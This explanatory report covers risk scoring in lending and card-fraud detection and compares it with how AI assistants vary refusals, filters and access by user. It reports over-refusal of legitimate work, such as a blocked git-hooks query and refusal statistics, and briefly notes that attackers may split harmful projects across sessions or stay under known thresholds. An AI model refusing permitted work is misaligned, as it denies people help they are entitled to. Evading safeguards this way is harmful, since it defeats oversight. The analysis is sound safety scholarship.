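# Adaptive risk scoring: its failures in credit and fraud detection, and what they mean for AI assistants that adjust safety to the user

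## How risk scores work in lending and fraud detection

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a person or transaction is to cause a defined loss or harm. Lenders use risk scores to decide who gets a loan and at what interest rate, and card companies use them to flag payments that may be fraudulent. In adaptive risk scoring, the company also revises the score, or the model that produces it, as new behaviour and outcomes come in. Lenders have used risk scores since the 1950s, and researchers and regulators have documented many failures. Some of these might recur in AI assistants, because the companies that run them now use somewhat similar methods to adjust refusals and access for individual users.

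Credit scoring began in the late 1950s in the credit departments of large stores and at finance companies, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). Bill Fair and Earl Isaac built the first commercial systems in 1958 for a finance company in St. Louis. The early "scorecards" were sheets of cardboard, according to Poon's *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (2007). The U.S. Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 governs the files that scores draw on, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and certain other traits. By the end of the 1970s, most of the largest American banks and card issuers used scoring. Fair and Isaac's company, now FICO, introduced its general-purpose credit score in 1989. In 1992 it added Falcon, a fraud detector built on neural networks, which learn patterns from past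 examples.

### From credit file to score

A scoring system consists of signals, recorded outcomes, a model, a cut-off, an action, a stored record and a routine for re-estimating the model.

The signals in consumer lending come mostly from credit files. Three national agencies in the United States (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) gather reports from more than 30,000 creditors, courts and debt collectors, generally once a month, and typically update their files within a week of receiving them. A model builder can compute hundreds of "characteristics" from each file, such as the number of recent late payments or the share of a credit limit in use. Most add little predictive power once a model includes the best few, and a typical model uses eight to fifteen, according to the Federal Reserve Board. Payment history matters most in the FICO score, accounting for about 35% of its predictive accuracy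 by the company's own estimate, followed by the amount of debt at about 30%.

Someone then has to define a bad outcome. *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores* (Sinay, Jiang and Jennings, 2025) counted a loan as good if it was at least 18 months old and the borrower had never fallen more than 30 days behind. It counted a loan as bad if the borrower fell 60 or more days behind in the first 18 months, or if the lender wrote the debt off. A loan whose borrower was once 45 days late and then caught up is neither. The score predicts only the outcome as defined, not whether the borrower is honest or the loan makes money. The lender also needs many bad outcomes to build the score, traditionally at least 1,500, and it observes outcomes only for the loans it made.

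The model relates the signals to the outcomes. The classic method is logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds. The odds are the number of good loans for every bad one, so at odds of 4 to 1, one loan in five goes bad. Each fact about the applicant multiplies the odds by some factor. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, each factor can be printed on a card as a number of points, and a clerk could score an applicant by adding them up.

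To get from log-odds to a familiar-looking score, the builder picks a base score, the odds that should go with it, and the number of points that doubles the odds (PDO):

Score = base score + (PDO ÷ ln 2) × (ln odds − ln base odds)

Sinay and colleagues set a base score of 650 at odds of 4.7 to 1, with the odds doubling every 30 points. A score of 680 should therefore mean odds of 9.4 to 1, and 620 should mean about 2.35 to 1. The toy scorecard below uses that scale. Its points are invented, and a real card would have more rows.

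| Characteristic | Applicant's answer | Points | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | everyone | 620 | 2.35 to 1 |
| Late payments in the past two years | none | +30 | × 2 |
| | one | 0 | none |
| | two or more | −30 | ÷ 2 |
| Share of credit limit in use | under 50% | +15 | × 1.4 |
| | 50% to 90% | 0 | none |
| | over 90% | −30 | ÷ 2 |
| Age of oldest account | over ten years | +15 | × 1.4 |
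| | two to ten years | 0 | none |
| | under two years | −15 | ÷ 1.4 |

An applicant with no late payments, a credit card close to its limit and a five-year-old account scores 620 + 30 − 30 + 0 = 620, which means odds of 2.35 to 1, or roughly a 30% chance of going bad. A loan officer with a firm rule against nearly full cards would have rejected this applicant, but on a scorecard the clean payment record offsets the nearly full card.

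Scores of this kind do sort people by risk. According to Fair Isaac figures reproduced by the Federal Reserve Board, about 40% of new accounts opened by Americans with FICO scores below 520 went seriously bad, compared with less than 1% for scores of 760 or more. But about 60% of the accounts in the lowest-scoring group did not go seriously bad, so a low score places someone in a risky group without establishing that they will default.

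### Where to put the cut-off

The cut-off is the score at which treatment changes. Each lender sets its own, and many set several, charging a different interest rate at each step.

There is a standard way to derive a cut-off from costs, which Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out and Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, restate more simply. Let p be the probability that the applicant will do the harm in question. A lender can make two mistakes. It can refuse someone harmless, which is a false positive and costs C_fp. Or it can approve someone who then defaults, which is a miss and costs C_fn. Count correct decisions as costing nothing. Then:

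- refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, since the refusal is a mistake only if the applicant is harmless;
- approving has an expected cost of p × C_fn.

Refusal is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_fp < p × C_fn. Collecting the p terms on one side gives the rule: refuse when

p > C_fp ÷ (C_fp + C_fn)

The cut-off is a 50% risk of default if both mistakes cost the same, but they rarely do. A well-known German credit dataset sets the cost of lending to a defaulter at 5 and the cost of turning away a good customer at 1, which puts the cut-off at 1 ÷ 6, or about 17%. (Elkan objects that these numbers measure the two losses from different starting points, but correcting this changes only the totals, not the cut-off.) A 17% risk means odds of 5 to 1 in favour of repayment, which is a score of about 653 on the scale above. The lender therefore refuses the applicant with 620 points, even though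 that applicant is more likely to repay than not.

The rule works only if a score corresponds to the probability the lender thinks it does. This is a problem with newer machine-learning models, whose raw output is a decimal between 0 and 1 that the lender must convert into points. Sinay and colleagues tried two ways of converting the same model's output. With the usual straight-line method, borrowers scoring around 650 turned out to have odds of 6.6 to 1 instead of the intended 4.7. Their own curved method came closer, at 4.3. A lender using the straight-line scores with a cut-off of 653 would have rejected people just below it whose actual risk was about 13%, low enough to accept under the lender's own cost calculation. The ranking of borrowers was fine with both methods.

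C_fp is the lender's cost of a wrongful refusal, mostly lost profit. The formula leaves out the harm to the person who needed the loan unless the lender decides to include it.

### Two ways for a score to change

After a lender decides, the person's credit file records that they applied, along with any repayments and missed payments. Credit agencies keep a lender's inquiry for up to 24 months, and bankruptcies and court judgments for seven or ten years, depending on the type. They recalculate the score from the latest file whenever a lender asks, rather than storing it.

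So a person's score can change while the model stays the same, which we call score updating. If the refused applicant pays the card down to below half its limit, the 30-point penalty becomes a 15-point bonus, the score rises from 620 to 665, and the same lender now approves the application.

The other kind of adaptation is model refitting. Because lending conditions change, the builder re-estimates the points using more recent loans, typically every couple of years. Under the U.S. Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 202.2 Definitions* (2022), a credit scoring system qualifies as "empirically derived" only if the lender periodically revalidates it and adjusts it to keep it predictive. If the newer loans show that a nearly full card is a weaker sign of risk than it used to be, the penalty might shrink from 30 points to 10. The applicant's score would then rise from 620 to 640 without the applicant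 doing anything, though refitting could just as easily have lowered it.

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) make much the same distinction in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, which sorts the ways a decision can feed back into the system that made it. They call it a "feature" loop when a borrower repays a loan and their score rises, and a "model" loop when the loan's outcome is added to the training data. A person harmed by a mistake in their own file can at least hope to find it and have it corrected, but a mistake in refitting harms everyone who shares the mis-weighted characteristic, even though nothing in their files is wrong.

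### Fraud scoring

Card fraud detection has the same parts, but it runs much faster and under worse conditions. The fullest account of a working system is by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, who modelled theirs on the one that their industrial partner used every day. It has five layers:

1. The payment terminal checks the PIN, the balance and whether the card is active.
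2. Fixed rules block payments that look plainly fraudulent, for example a purchase on an unsecured website.
3. Scoring rules, which investigators write by hand, compare the purchase with the cardholder's history. A purchase on a different continent less than an hour after the last one might get a fraud score of 0.95.
4. A trained model estimates the probability of fraud from many signals at once.
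5. Human investigators look at the most suspicious cases and phone the cardholders.

Only the terminal and the blocking rules act within milliseconds, before the payment goes through. The scoring rules and the model run just afterwards, in time to block the card and prevent the next fraud, as the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* explains.

Fraud is rare. It made up about 0.2% of the more than 75 million payments in the two datasets that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied. Reliable outcomes are scarce too, because investigators can check only a few alerts a day. For all other payments, the company waits for cardholders to complain, and after perhaps a month it marks every undisputed payment as genuine, including some frauds that nobody noticed. This is shorter than the 18 months or more that a lender waits to learn how a loan turned out, but the company must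 still decide on each payment within milliseconds, long before it knows the outcome.

Unlike a borrower who loses a job and stops paying, a card thief is deliberately trying to get past the model, and changes tactics when the old ones stop working. Honest customers' behavior changes too, since they shop differently during the holidays. Companies typically retrain a fraud model at the end of each day, while a credit model can go a couple of years between refits.

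The cut-off also works differently, partly because the cost of a miss depends on the size of the purchase. In Elkan's illustrative figures, refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20 in annoyance, refusing a thief is worth $20, approving a fraud loses the whole amount, and approving an honest purchase earns 2% of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 purchase only if the chance of fraud is above 23%, but it should refuse a $1,000 purchase if the chance is above about 4%, so it can make sense to block a payment that is almost certainly legitimate.

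The cut-off often depends on how many cases staff can check rather than on a cost formula. If investigators can check 100 cards a day, the cut-off is the score of the hundredth-riskiest card. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore judge a fraud model chiefly by its precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly risky. In their example, investigators check 100 cards and find 40 of the 50 that thieves used that day, so the system's precision is 40% and it has caught 80% of the compromised cards.

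### Rare harms and false alarms

A precision of 40% is rather good for a system that catches four-fifths of its targets when the harm is rare. Harmless cases then far outnumber harmful ones, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 0.1% are malicious (the base rate). Its detector flags 90% of the malicious users and only 1% of the harmless ones.

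| | Users | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 | 989,110 |

Of the 10,890 people flagged, 900 are malicious, so precision is 900 ÷ 10,890, or 8.3%. More than nine in ten flagged people are harmless, even though the detector wrongly flags only 1% of harmless people.

Blocking everyone flagged stops 900 malicious users and wrongly shuts out 9,990 others. This is worthwhile only if 900 × C_fn is greater than 9,990 × C_fp, which means a miss has to cost more than 11 times as much as a wrongful block. (The cut-off formula gives the same answer, since 8.3% is the cut-off when C_fn is 11.1 times C_fp.) A miss surely costs that much for some harms, but for many it doesn't, and a company that never writes down the two costs can't tell which case it is in.

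The same detector would work well in lending. In the data of Sinay and colleagues, about one loan in six went bad at scores around 650. At that rate, catching 90% of bad loans and wrongly flagging 1% of good ones would give a precision of about 95%. The difference comes entirely from how common bad cases are. Ling and Sheng note that base rates and costs are interchangeable in this kind of decision, so doubling the share of bad cases has the same effect as doubling the cost of a miss.

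People are bad at judging, without doing the arithmetic, how many alarms will be false when the thing being detected is rare. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson then considers software that monitors a computer network for break-ins, assuming a million log entries a day, of which 20 come from real intrusions. Even if the software catches every intrusion, a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 entries means that only about 2% of alarms are genuine. For two-thirds to be genuine, the false alarm rate has to fall to around one in 100,000. Axelsson expected that staff facing mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all of them, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues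 worry that fraud investigators will do the same.

Catching more malicious users therefore does little to improve precision. If the detector in the table caught all 1,000 malicious users instead of 900, precision would rise only from 8.3% to 9.1%. If it still caught 900 but wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless users instead of 1%, precision would rise to 47%.

A single detector may not be able to achieve that tenfold improvement, and adding a second check is often easier. Suppose the service puts the 10,890 flagged users through another test that is equally accurate and whose errors are independent of the first test's. It flags 90% of the malicious users in this group, or 810, and 1% of the harmless ones, or about 100. Precision rises to 89%, but the number of malicious users who slip through also rises, from 100 to 190. As in the scorecard, each separate piece of evidence multiplies the odds.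 After the first flag, the odds that a user was malicious were about 1 to 11. The second flag multiplies them by 90 (the ratio of 90% to 1%), giving about 8 to 1.

The second check improves precision only if it is independent of the first. If it used the same signals and repeated the same mistakes, the 9,990 harmless users would fail again and precision would stay at 8.3%, but everyone involved would be more confident in the result. Fraud teams make the second check independent by asking the cardholder, through an investigator's phone call or, in some newer systems, a text message. If a customer has lent a card number to a relative abroad, two different models that both use purchase locations may flag the purchases as theft, but the customer can explain them in one reply.

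## How AI assistants vary their safety behaviour from user to user

An AI assistant can give two people different answers to the same message because of what the company behind it knows or guesses about each of them. User-level safety adjustment means any change in an assistant's refusals, filters or access that depends on who the user is or what they did before. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both do this and have published a fair amount about how.

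Some adjustments are based on inferred risk, which the company estimates from a user's behaviour, much as a fraud model estimates risk from a purchase. Others are based on verified access, which requires users to prove their identity, age or role, as a cardholder does when a fraud investigator calls. A wrong estimate can restrict someone who did nothing wrong and doesn't know the company was estimating their risk. Verification mostly fails people who lack the right documents.

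### Restrictions after repeated flags

According to Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety*, the company uses detection models to flag content that may break its usage policy, and a filter may then block the reply. Anthropic can temporarily make the detection models more sensitive for users who break the policy repeatedly. It lifts these "enhanced safety filters" after a period with few or no violations.

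Base rates are one reason to vary safety behaviour by user. A company might block a message once the chance of harm passes one in six, the cut-off from the German credit data. If one message in 1,000 from ordinary users is malicious, a message's content has to multiply the odds by about 200 to justify blocking it. For a user whose record suggests that one message in 20 is malicious, a factor of about 4 is enough. The company could then reasonably answer an ambiguous question about picking locks for most people but block it for this user.

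But the calculation only works if the record is right. If the earlier flags were false positives, say because the user writes crime novels, Anthropic has made the detector more sensitive for someone it already misclassifies. Anthropic acknowledges that its filters produce both false positives and false negatives, but gives no rate for either. It may keep flagged chats for up to two years and the scores from its safety classifiers for up to seven, which is as long as American credit agencies keep some bankruptcies on file. Anthropic doesn't specify how far back the enhanced filters look, so it may not use the scores for that whole time.

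OpenAI sells access to its models through an API, an interface that other companies use to build their own products, so a dangerous user may be a customer of one of those companies. Anthropic's filters for Claude users avoid this complication. OpenAI explains in its developer guide that it sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach the high risk levels gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. One person misusing a homework app could therefore make it unavailable to everyone else.

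A developer can attach a safety identifier, a stable code for the person using the app, to each request so that OpenAI can act against that one person. Ideally the code is a scrambled version of the person's email address or user number, so that OpenAI never receives the original. OpenAI may first delay the reply while it runs extra checks. If it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the identifier, and it currently has no way to unblock one. These measures currently target suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. They depend heavily on the developer, who doesn't have to use identifiers and who is responsible for stopping a blocked user from opening another account.

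OpenAI has separate rules for hacking, set out in *Cybersecurity checks*. When suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI temporarily cuts off access to the models it rates as most capable in cybersecurity. If the developer uses identifiers for individual users, OpenAI can suspend just the one user, after warnings and human review. Otherwise it may suspend the whole organisation. The restriction normally ends after seven days. OpenAI is still calibrating the system and expects it to flag some legitimate security research.

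All these systems add a control outside the model, such as a filter or a lock. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI trained a second, stricter set of refusals into the model itself. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company switches these on for accounts it assesses as higher risk. Astra then refuses most "dual-use" cybersecurity requests (those useful to both attackers and defenders), which it would normally answer. OpenAI's monitoring also uses more context for these users.

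The stricter refusals are one of several measures OpenAI can take against an account. It can also add monitoring, tighten the automatic blocking, prompt the user to apply for verified access, withdraw the most advanced biology or cybersecurity capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, quotes the company as saying it may also route prompts to less capable models. Bans are not rare in this industry. Anthropic counted 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025.

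OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and accepts that it will catch some valuable defensive work. It is hard to judge how coarse the tool is. For biology, where Astra has a similar stricter setting, OpenAI reports a score of 0.977 for how safely the model responds under that setting, but no matching figure for how many harmless requests it refuses. Outsiders therefore can't weigh the harm from false positives against the benefit.

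### Guessing who is under 18

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. The model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. According to *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026), it uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day the person is active, and usage patterns over time. *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page from late 2026, also lists the general topics the user talks about.

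If the model predicts that a user is a minor, OpenAI moves the account into ChatGPT for Teens. This version limits graphic violence, sexual or violent role play, dangerous viral challenges and content that promotes extreme dieting, among other things. OpenAI also trained Astra to apply stricter rules to users it knows or predicts to be under 18, for example by refusing romantic role play.

OpenAI's age predictions can change, so an adult who has used the ordinary version for a year may be moved to the teen version, even if they gave a date of birth when they signed up. OpenAI then sends an email and a prompt to verify. The user can show a government ID or take a selfie through Persona, an outside identity-checking company, which deletes the images within seven days. Once the user has verified, OpenAI stops predicting their age. This step-up check has a more lasting effect than a fraud team's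 phone call, because a cardholder who confirms one purchase still faces the fraud model on the next.

When the model is unsure of a user's age, OpenAI defaults to the teen version. In terms of the cost formula, it has judged that giving a 15-year-old the adult version is worse than giving an adult the teen version, so it has set a low cut-off. This seems defensible, especially since adults can correct the mistake with a selfie. But the number of adults affected depends on the model's accuracy and on how many users are under 18. OpenAI publishes neither figure, though it concedes that age prediction "is not perfect".

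A wrong guess about a user's age has worse consequences on Claude, which has no teen version. Anthropic requires every user to be an adult, and its *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that the mobile app blocks anyone whose app store account identifies them as under 18. Anthropic also does its own checks for signs of a user's age. In May 2026, a user of AppleVis, a forum for blind and low-vision people who use Apple products, posted *Help with age verification* after Anthropic paused their account over "signals" that a child had used it. The face check failed every time, and the link to it was due to expire after 28 days. We can't tell from one forum post how often this happens, but it does show that a selfie isn't a quick fix for everybody.

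### Notes carried between conversations

A person might mention on Monday that they want to hurt a former colleague, and on Thursday ask in a new chat how to find out where someone lives. Thursday's question looks ordinary by itself. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries for cases like this. They are short factual notes about earlier conversations that may be relevant to a serious risk of suicide, self-harm or harm to others.

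A separate model, trained for safety reasoning, writes the notes. OpenAI keeps them for a limited, unspecified time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note and how long it should count. The notes are separate from ChatGPT's ordinary memory feature, and according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, turning that feature off doesn't disable them.

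OpenAI tested the change on difficult, high-risk conversations written for the test. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, gave the intended safe response 52% more often in cases of harm to others and 39% more often in cases of suicide and self-harm. These are probably real improvements, but OpenAI left out the starting rates. A 52% gain could be a rise from 30% to 46%, with most cases still not getting the intended response, or from 60% to 91%.

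OpenAI also graded the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. If the lowest mark is 1, that accuracy average could mean that two-thirds of the notes contain a slight error, or that one in six is badly wrong and the rest are perfect. The difference matters a great deal because a note may record that somebody talked about killing a person.

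In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with the notes and replies written without them. That is reassuring for ordinary requests, such as recipes and homework help, but a mistaken note is more likely to hurt someone whose later question is close to what the assistant would refuse, such as a nurse who asks about overdoses a week after venting about a bad shift. OpenAI reports no test of such cases.

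OpenAI may extend the method to biology and cybersecurity, which would be a considerable change. The current notes mostly concern people in crisis, whom ChatGPT can help as well as refuse, whereas a note about a suspected hacker would work more like a fraud flag.

### Access for people who prove who they are

Verified access loosens the rules for people who qualify. OpenAI began a pilot in February 2026 and now runs it as Daybreak, which has two tiers called Blue and Red. Individuals can apply for Blue if they are adults and verify their identity. Red is for approved organisations that do advanced security testing. Even after approval, users get reduced refusals only if an administrator has enabled them for that user or project and the request itself has Daybreak turned on.

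In OpenAI's tests for the Astra system card, Daybreak Blue raised the model's completion rate from 2.4% under ordinary safeguards to 92% on tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit (code that shows a security flaw is real). On simulated attacks of the kind companies commission on themselves, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Astra still fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of arbitrary hacking requests, so Blue did not turn off all the safeguards.

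Who can get fewer refusals depends on the model. According to a November 2026 help page from OpenAI, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and several older models, but on Astra it does so only inside an organisation that also has Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 models require Red approval. An independent researcher who passes every check open to individuals therefore generally gets the same refusals as everyone else on OpenAI's newest models.

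Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins, and individuals can get it with a paid plan, a government ID and possibly a selfie. Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks, with up to 75 approved users each. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank payments. It covers up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

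A testing firm can apply for the middle tier with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A small firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with certificates in offensive security, public information about its services, and a recent test report or client reference. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data in every tier. Members must generally let Anthropic keep their data so it can monitor for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access whenever it sees activity that breaks its policies.

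Anthropic sometimes asks for proof of identity outside this programme too. Its *Identity verification on Claude* mentions prompts when users access certain capabilities and during "routine platform integrity checks". Persona also handles these identity checks, and keeps the IDs and selfies on its own systems.

Other companies use some of the same methods. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the technology analysis firm Futurum Group, notes that Google reserves the most cyber-capable configuration of Gemini 3.8 Flash for a separate access tier. Microsoft checks ages across its accounts, using facial age estimation or documents, and treats people who don't complete a check as unverified.

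| System | Signal | Length of memory | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inferred risk* | | | |
| Enhanced safety filters (Anthropic) | Repeated policy violations | Until a period of few or no violations; length unpublished | More sensitive detectors |
| API risk thresholds (OpenAI) | Repeated high-risk requests | Usually seven days between warning and cut-off; no way to undo an identifier block | Errors, delayed replies, loss of access |
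| Cybersecurity checks (OpenAI) | Suspicious activity above a threshold | Seven days | Loss of access for a user or organisation |
| Stricter refusals in Astra (OpenAI) | Account assessed as higher risk | Unpublished | Refusal of most dual-use cybersecurity requests |
| Age prediction (OpenAI) | Topics, hours of use, account age, stated age | Predictions can change until the user verifies | Teen version |
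| Safety summaries (OpenAI) | Earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others | "Limited time"; length unpublished | More cautious replies |
| *Verified access* | | | |
| Daybreak Blue and Red (OpenAI) | Identity, organisation, purpose | No fixed term published | Fewer refusals on certain models |
| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Identity, type of work, professional evidence | Until Anthropic narrows or withdraws it | Fewer blocks, depending on the tier |

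Both companies publish far more about verified access than about inferred risk. A penetration tester can look up which certificates Anthropic accepts, but users can't find out how many violations lead to enhanced filters. Some of this secrecy makes sense. OpenAI withholds details of its safeguards that attackers could use, and someone who knows a threshold can stay just below it, whereas knowing that Persona asks for a passport doesn't help anyone get a false one.

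The same reasoning doesn't apply to error rates. If OpenAI announced that it had mistakenly put, say, 3% of its adult users in the teen version, teenagers wouldn't learn from that how to get out of it.

### The case for adjusting to the user

The basic argument is that a request alone often doesn't show whether answering it is safe. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks the model to find vulnerabilities in their code. The person could use the same words whether they wanted to fix the flaws or exploit them.

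Suppose 1,000 people ask for a working exploit for a known flaw, and 900 are defenders and 100 are attackers. If helping an attacker does 19 times as much harm as refusing a defender, the company does less harm by refusing whenever the chance that a user is an attacker is above 5%. A company that sees only the request faces a 10% risk each time, so it refuses all 1,000 people, and 900 of those refusals are mistakes. If it can verify 600 of the defenders, and wrongly verifies six attackers along with them, the risk in the verified group is about 1%, and it can help everyone in that group. It could not have done this by reading the requests more carefully, because the defenders and attackers wrote the same thing.

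Applying the same safety rules to every user can interfere with professionals' legitimate work. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, about new configuration options for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when programmers save changes to a project. Claude's new cybersecurity safeguards blocked the request. A better detector might have allowed it without knowing anything about Helton. But the ordinary rules block nearly all the exploit work in OpenAI's tests, including some that defenders need.

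Another argument is that some misuse shows only over time. When OpenAI planned Astra's safeguards, it assumed that an attacker might split a harmful project into steps that are each permissible and spread them over several sessions or accounts. A system that judges each message on its own can't detect this. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) makes the same point about violence, where a message that seems harmless can be part of a worrying pattern. In the process it describes, automated systems flag content, and trained reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and past behaviour before deciding what it means.

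Researchers have tried to turn the general idea into a formula. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *PSG-Agent*, start from a suggestion to take an over-the-counter painkiller for a headache. This is fine for most healthy adults and may seriously harm someone who takes blood thinners or has poor kidney function. They therefore define the risk of an action *a* in a way that depends on the person:

R(a | U, C) = w₁ × r₁(a | U, C) + w₂ × r₂(a | U, C) + … + w_D × r_D(a | U, C)

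Here U is the user's profile and C is the history of their interactions with the assistant. Each r is the risk of one kind of harm, such as leaking sensitive data, and each w is the weight given to that harm. A uniform rule would use the same formula without U and C.

PSG-Agent uses one language model to read the chat history and fill in a profile of the user, including age, health, job, personality and mood, with a confidence score for each entry. Another model combines the profile with the current request into a risk score from 0 to 100, then uses the score to choose one of four decisions: allow, allow with safeguards, refuse but offer an alternative, or refuse. This second model also uses a ledger of the user's recent violations, which can make it more cautious, much as a record of violations does at Anthropic. PSG-Agent also checks the assistant's plan, its use of tools and its final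 reply.

Wu and colleagues tested this on about 2,900 cases in which a change to the profile can change the right answer. They wrote 132 by hand and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate the others, along with matching chat histories. PSG-Agent made the right decision 79.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% for GPT-4o when it saw only the request. PSG-Agent identified 62% of the cases that called for a refusal, compared with 25% for GPT-4o. Giving GPT-4o the chat history as well made no difference. It seems the relevant facts had to be written down for it first, which is roughly what OpenAI's safety summaries do, though a newer model might not need this step.

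The results look weaker when base rates are taken into account. The published figures imply that about 48% of the test cases called for a refusal, and that PSG-Agent wrongly refused about 3.7% of the others. This gives the 94% precision (the share of refusals that were correct) that Wu and colleagues report. If only 1% of real requests were dangerous for the person asking, the same error rates would give a precision of about 14%, so roughly six out of seven refusals would be mistakes. The user profiles were also unreliable. PSG-Agent got health details right 89% of the time, but age, gender and marital status only 68%, and personality and mood 61%, even though GPT-4o had written the chat histories specifically to reflect the profiles.

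### The case for the same rules for everyone

The same painkiller example can also support uniform rules. The maker doesn't know who has bad kidneys, so it puts a warning leaflet in every box. An assistant can likewise give everyone the warning, or it can ask, as a pharmacist does, whether the person takes any other medicines. Either approach protects the patient without keeping a file on anyone's health. Wu and colleagues compared PSG-Agent with other automated safeguards and with plain GPT-4o, but not with an assistant that asks such questions, so their results don't show that the profile is necessary.

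Asking works because the patient wants to avoid harm and so has good reason to answer truthfully. An attacker will lie, so defenders of uniform rules need other arguments when the risk is misuse. One is that verifying a user's identity doesn't establish their intent. OpenAI itself plans for attackers who take over a trusted account and for trusted users who go beyond their approved work. A request that is too dangerous to allow from a stranger may still be too dangerous to allow from a verified firm's account, since its password may have been stolen. Both companies partly accept this argument, since they keep some prohibitions at every tier.

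Verified access can also leave unverified people worse off. In the example above, the 394 people who remain unverified include 94 attackers, so the risk in that group is 24%, up from 10% before anyone was verified. This doesn't affect requests for the exploit, which the company was already refusing them. But if the same mix of people made a milder request with a cut-off of 15%, the company would have answered everyone before verification. If it applies the cut-off afterwards, it refuses the whole unverified group, including 300 honest people who are no riskier than before.

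Some users had no way to verify themselves. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that eligibility depends partly on the legal environment an organisation operates in, including the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. It also says that Anthropic is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns about misuse are sensible, but they mean that a careful defender may be refused because of the country it works in, however good its evidence.

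Adjusting safety to the user also raises a privacy problem, because the company has to keep a record of each person, which it wouldn't need if its rules considered only the request. The more accurate the company wants to be, the more it has to collect. That can include a passport, a history of late-night chats, or a note that the user was suicidal one week, which stays in use even when the user has turned memory off.

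Uniform rules also have drawbacks, which their supporters sometimes overlook. If a company makes its rule strict enough for strangers, security defenders get 2.4% of their exploits. Loosening the rule to suit professionals gives attackers the same help. A rule that ignores a user's earlier conversations also can't catch a plan spread over a month. Based on what the companies have published, the case for adjusting safety to the user is strongest for verified access in cybersecurity, where OpenAI has measured what defenders gain. It is much weaker for restrictions based on inferred risk, because neither company has shown how often it restricts the wrong person.

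Applying the same rules to everyone also makes an assistant easier to check. A user who is refused can ask a colleague to try the same words, and a researcher with a new account can find out what the assistant will do for the public. If the rules vary by user, the colleague may get an answer that the user can't, and the researcher learns only how the company treats new accounts.

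## Scores that learn only from the cases they let through

A lender that turns down an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid, so its recorded outcomes, or "labels", cover only the applicants it approved. Researchers call these selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses the example of bail, where the judge must release a defendant before the court can learn whether they fail to return.

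Suppose 1,000 people with similar credit files apply for a loan. The lender approves 200, and 20 of those default. The default rate for all 1,000 could be as low as 2%, if none of the 800 rejected applicants would have defaulted, or as high as 82%, if all of them would have. Collecting more data in the same way wouldn't narrow this range, which would be the same for 100,000 applicants with the same proportions.

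Now suppose the lender approves 50 of the 800 at random and six default. That suggests a default rate of 12% among the rejected, or about 96 of the 800. Adding the 20 known defaults gives 116, or 11.6% of all applicants. The sample is small, so the true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 21%, but the 50 loans still rule out most of the original range.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a lender that made small loans in Spain and approved 1,967 applicants at random. Of these, 66% fell behind on payments for at least three months in a row, compared with 39% of the 39,579 applicants Monedo had accepted in the normal way.

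Selective labels also make a model look better than it is. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that kept retraining its model on the loans it had approved. Tests on earlier approved loans suggested that about 1.4% of the loans the model chose would go bad. On a representative sample of applicants, the figure was 21%. The first test was too easy because an earlier version of the model had already removed most of the risky applicants. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the system it is supposed to improve.

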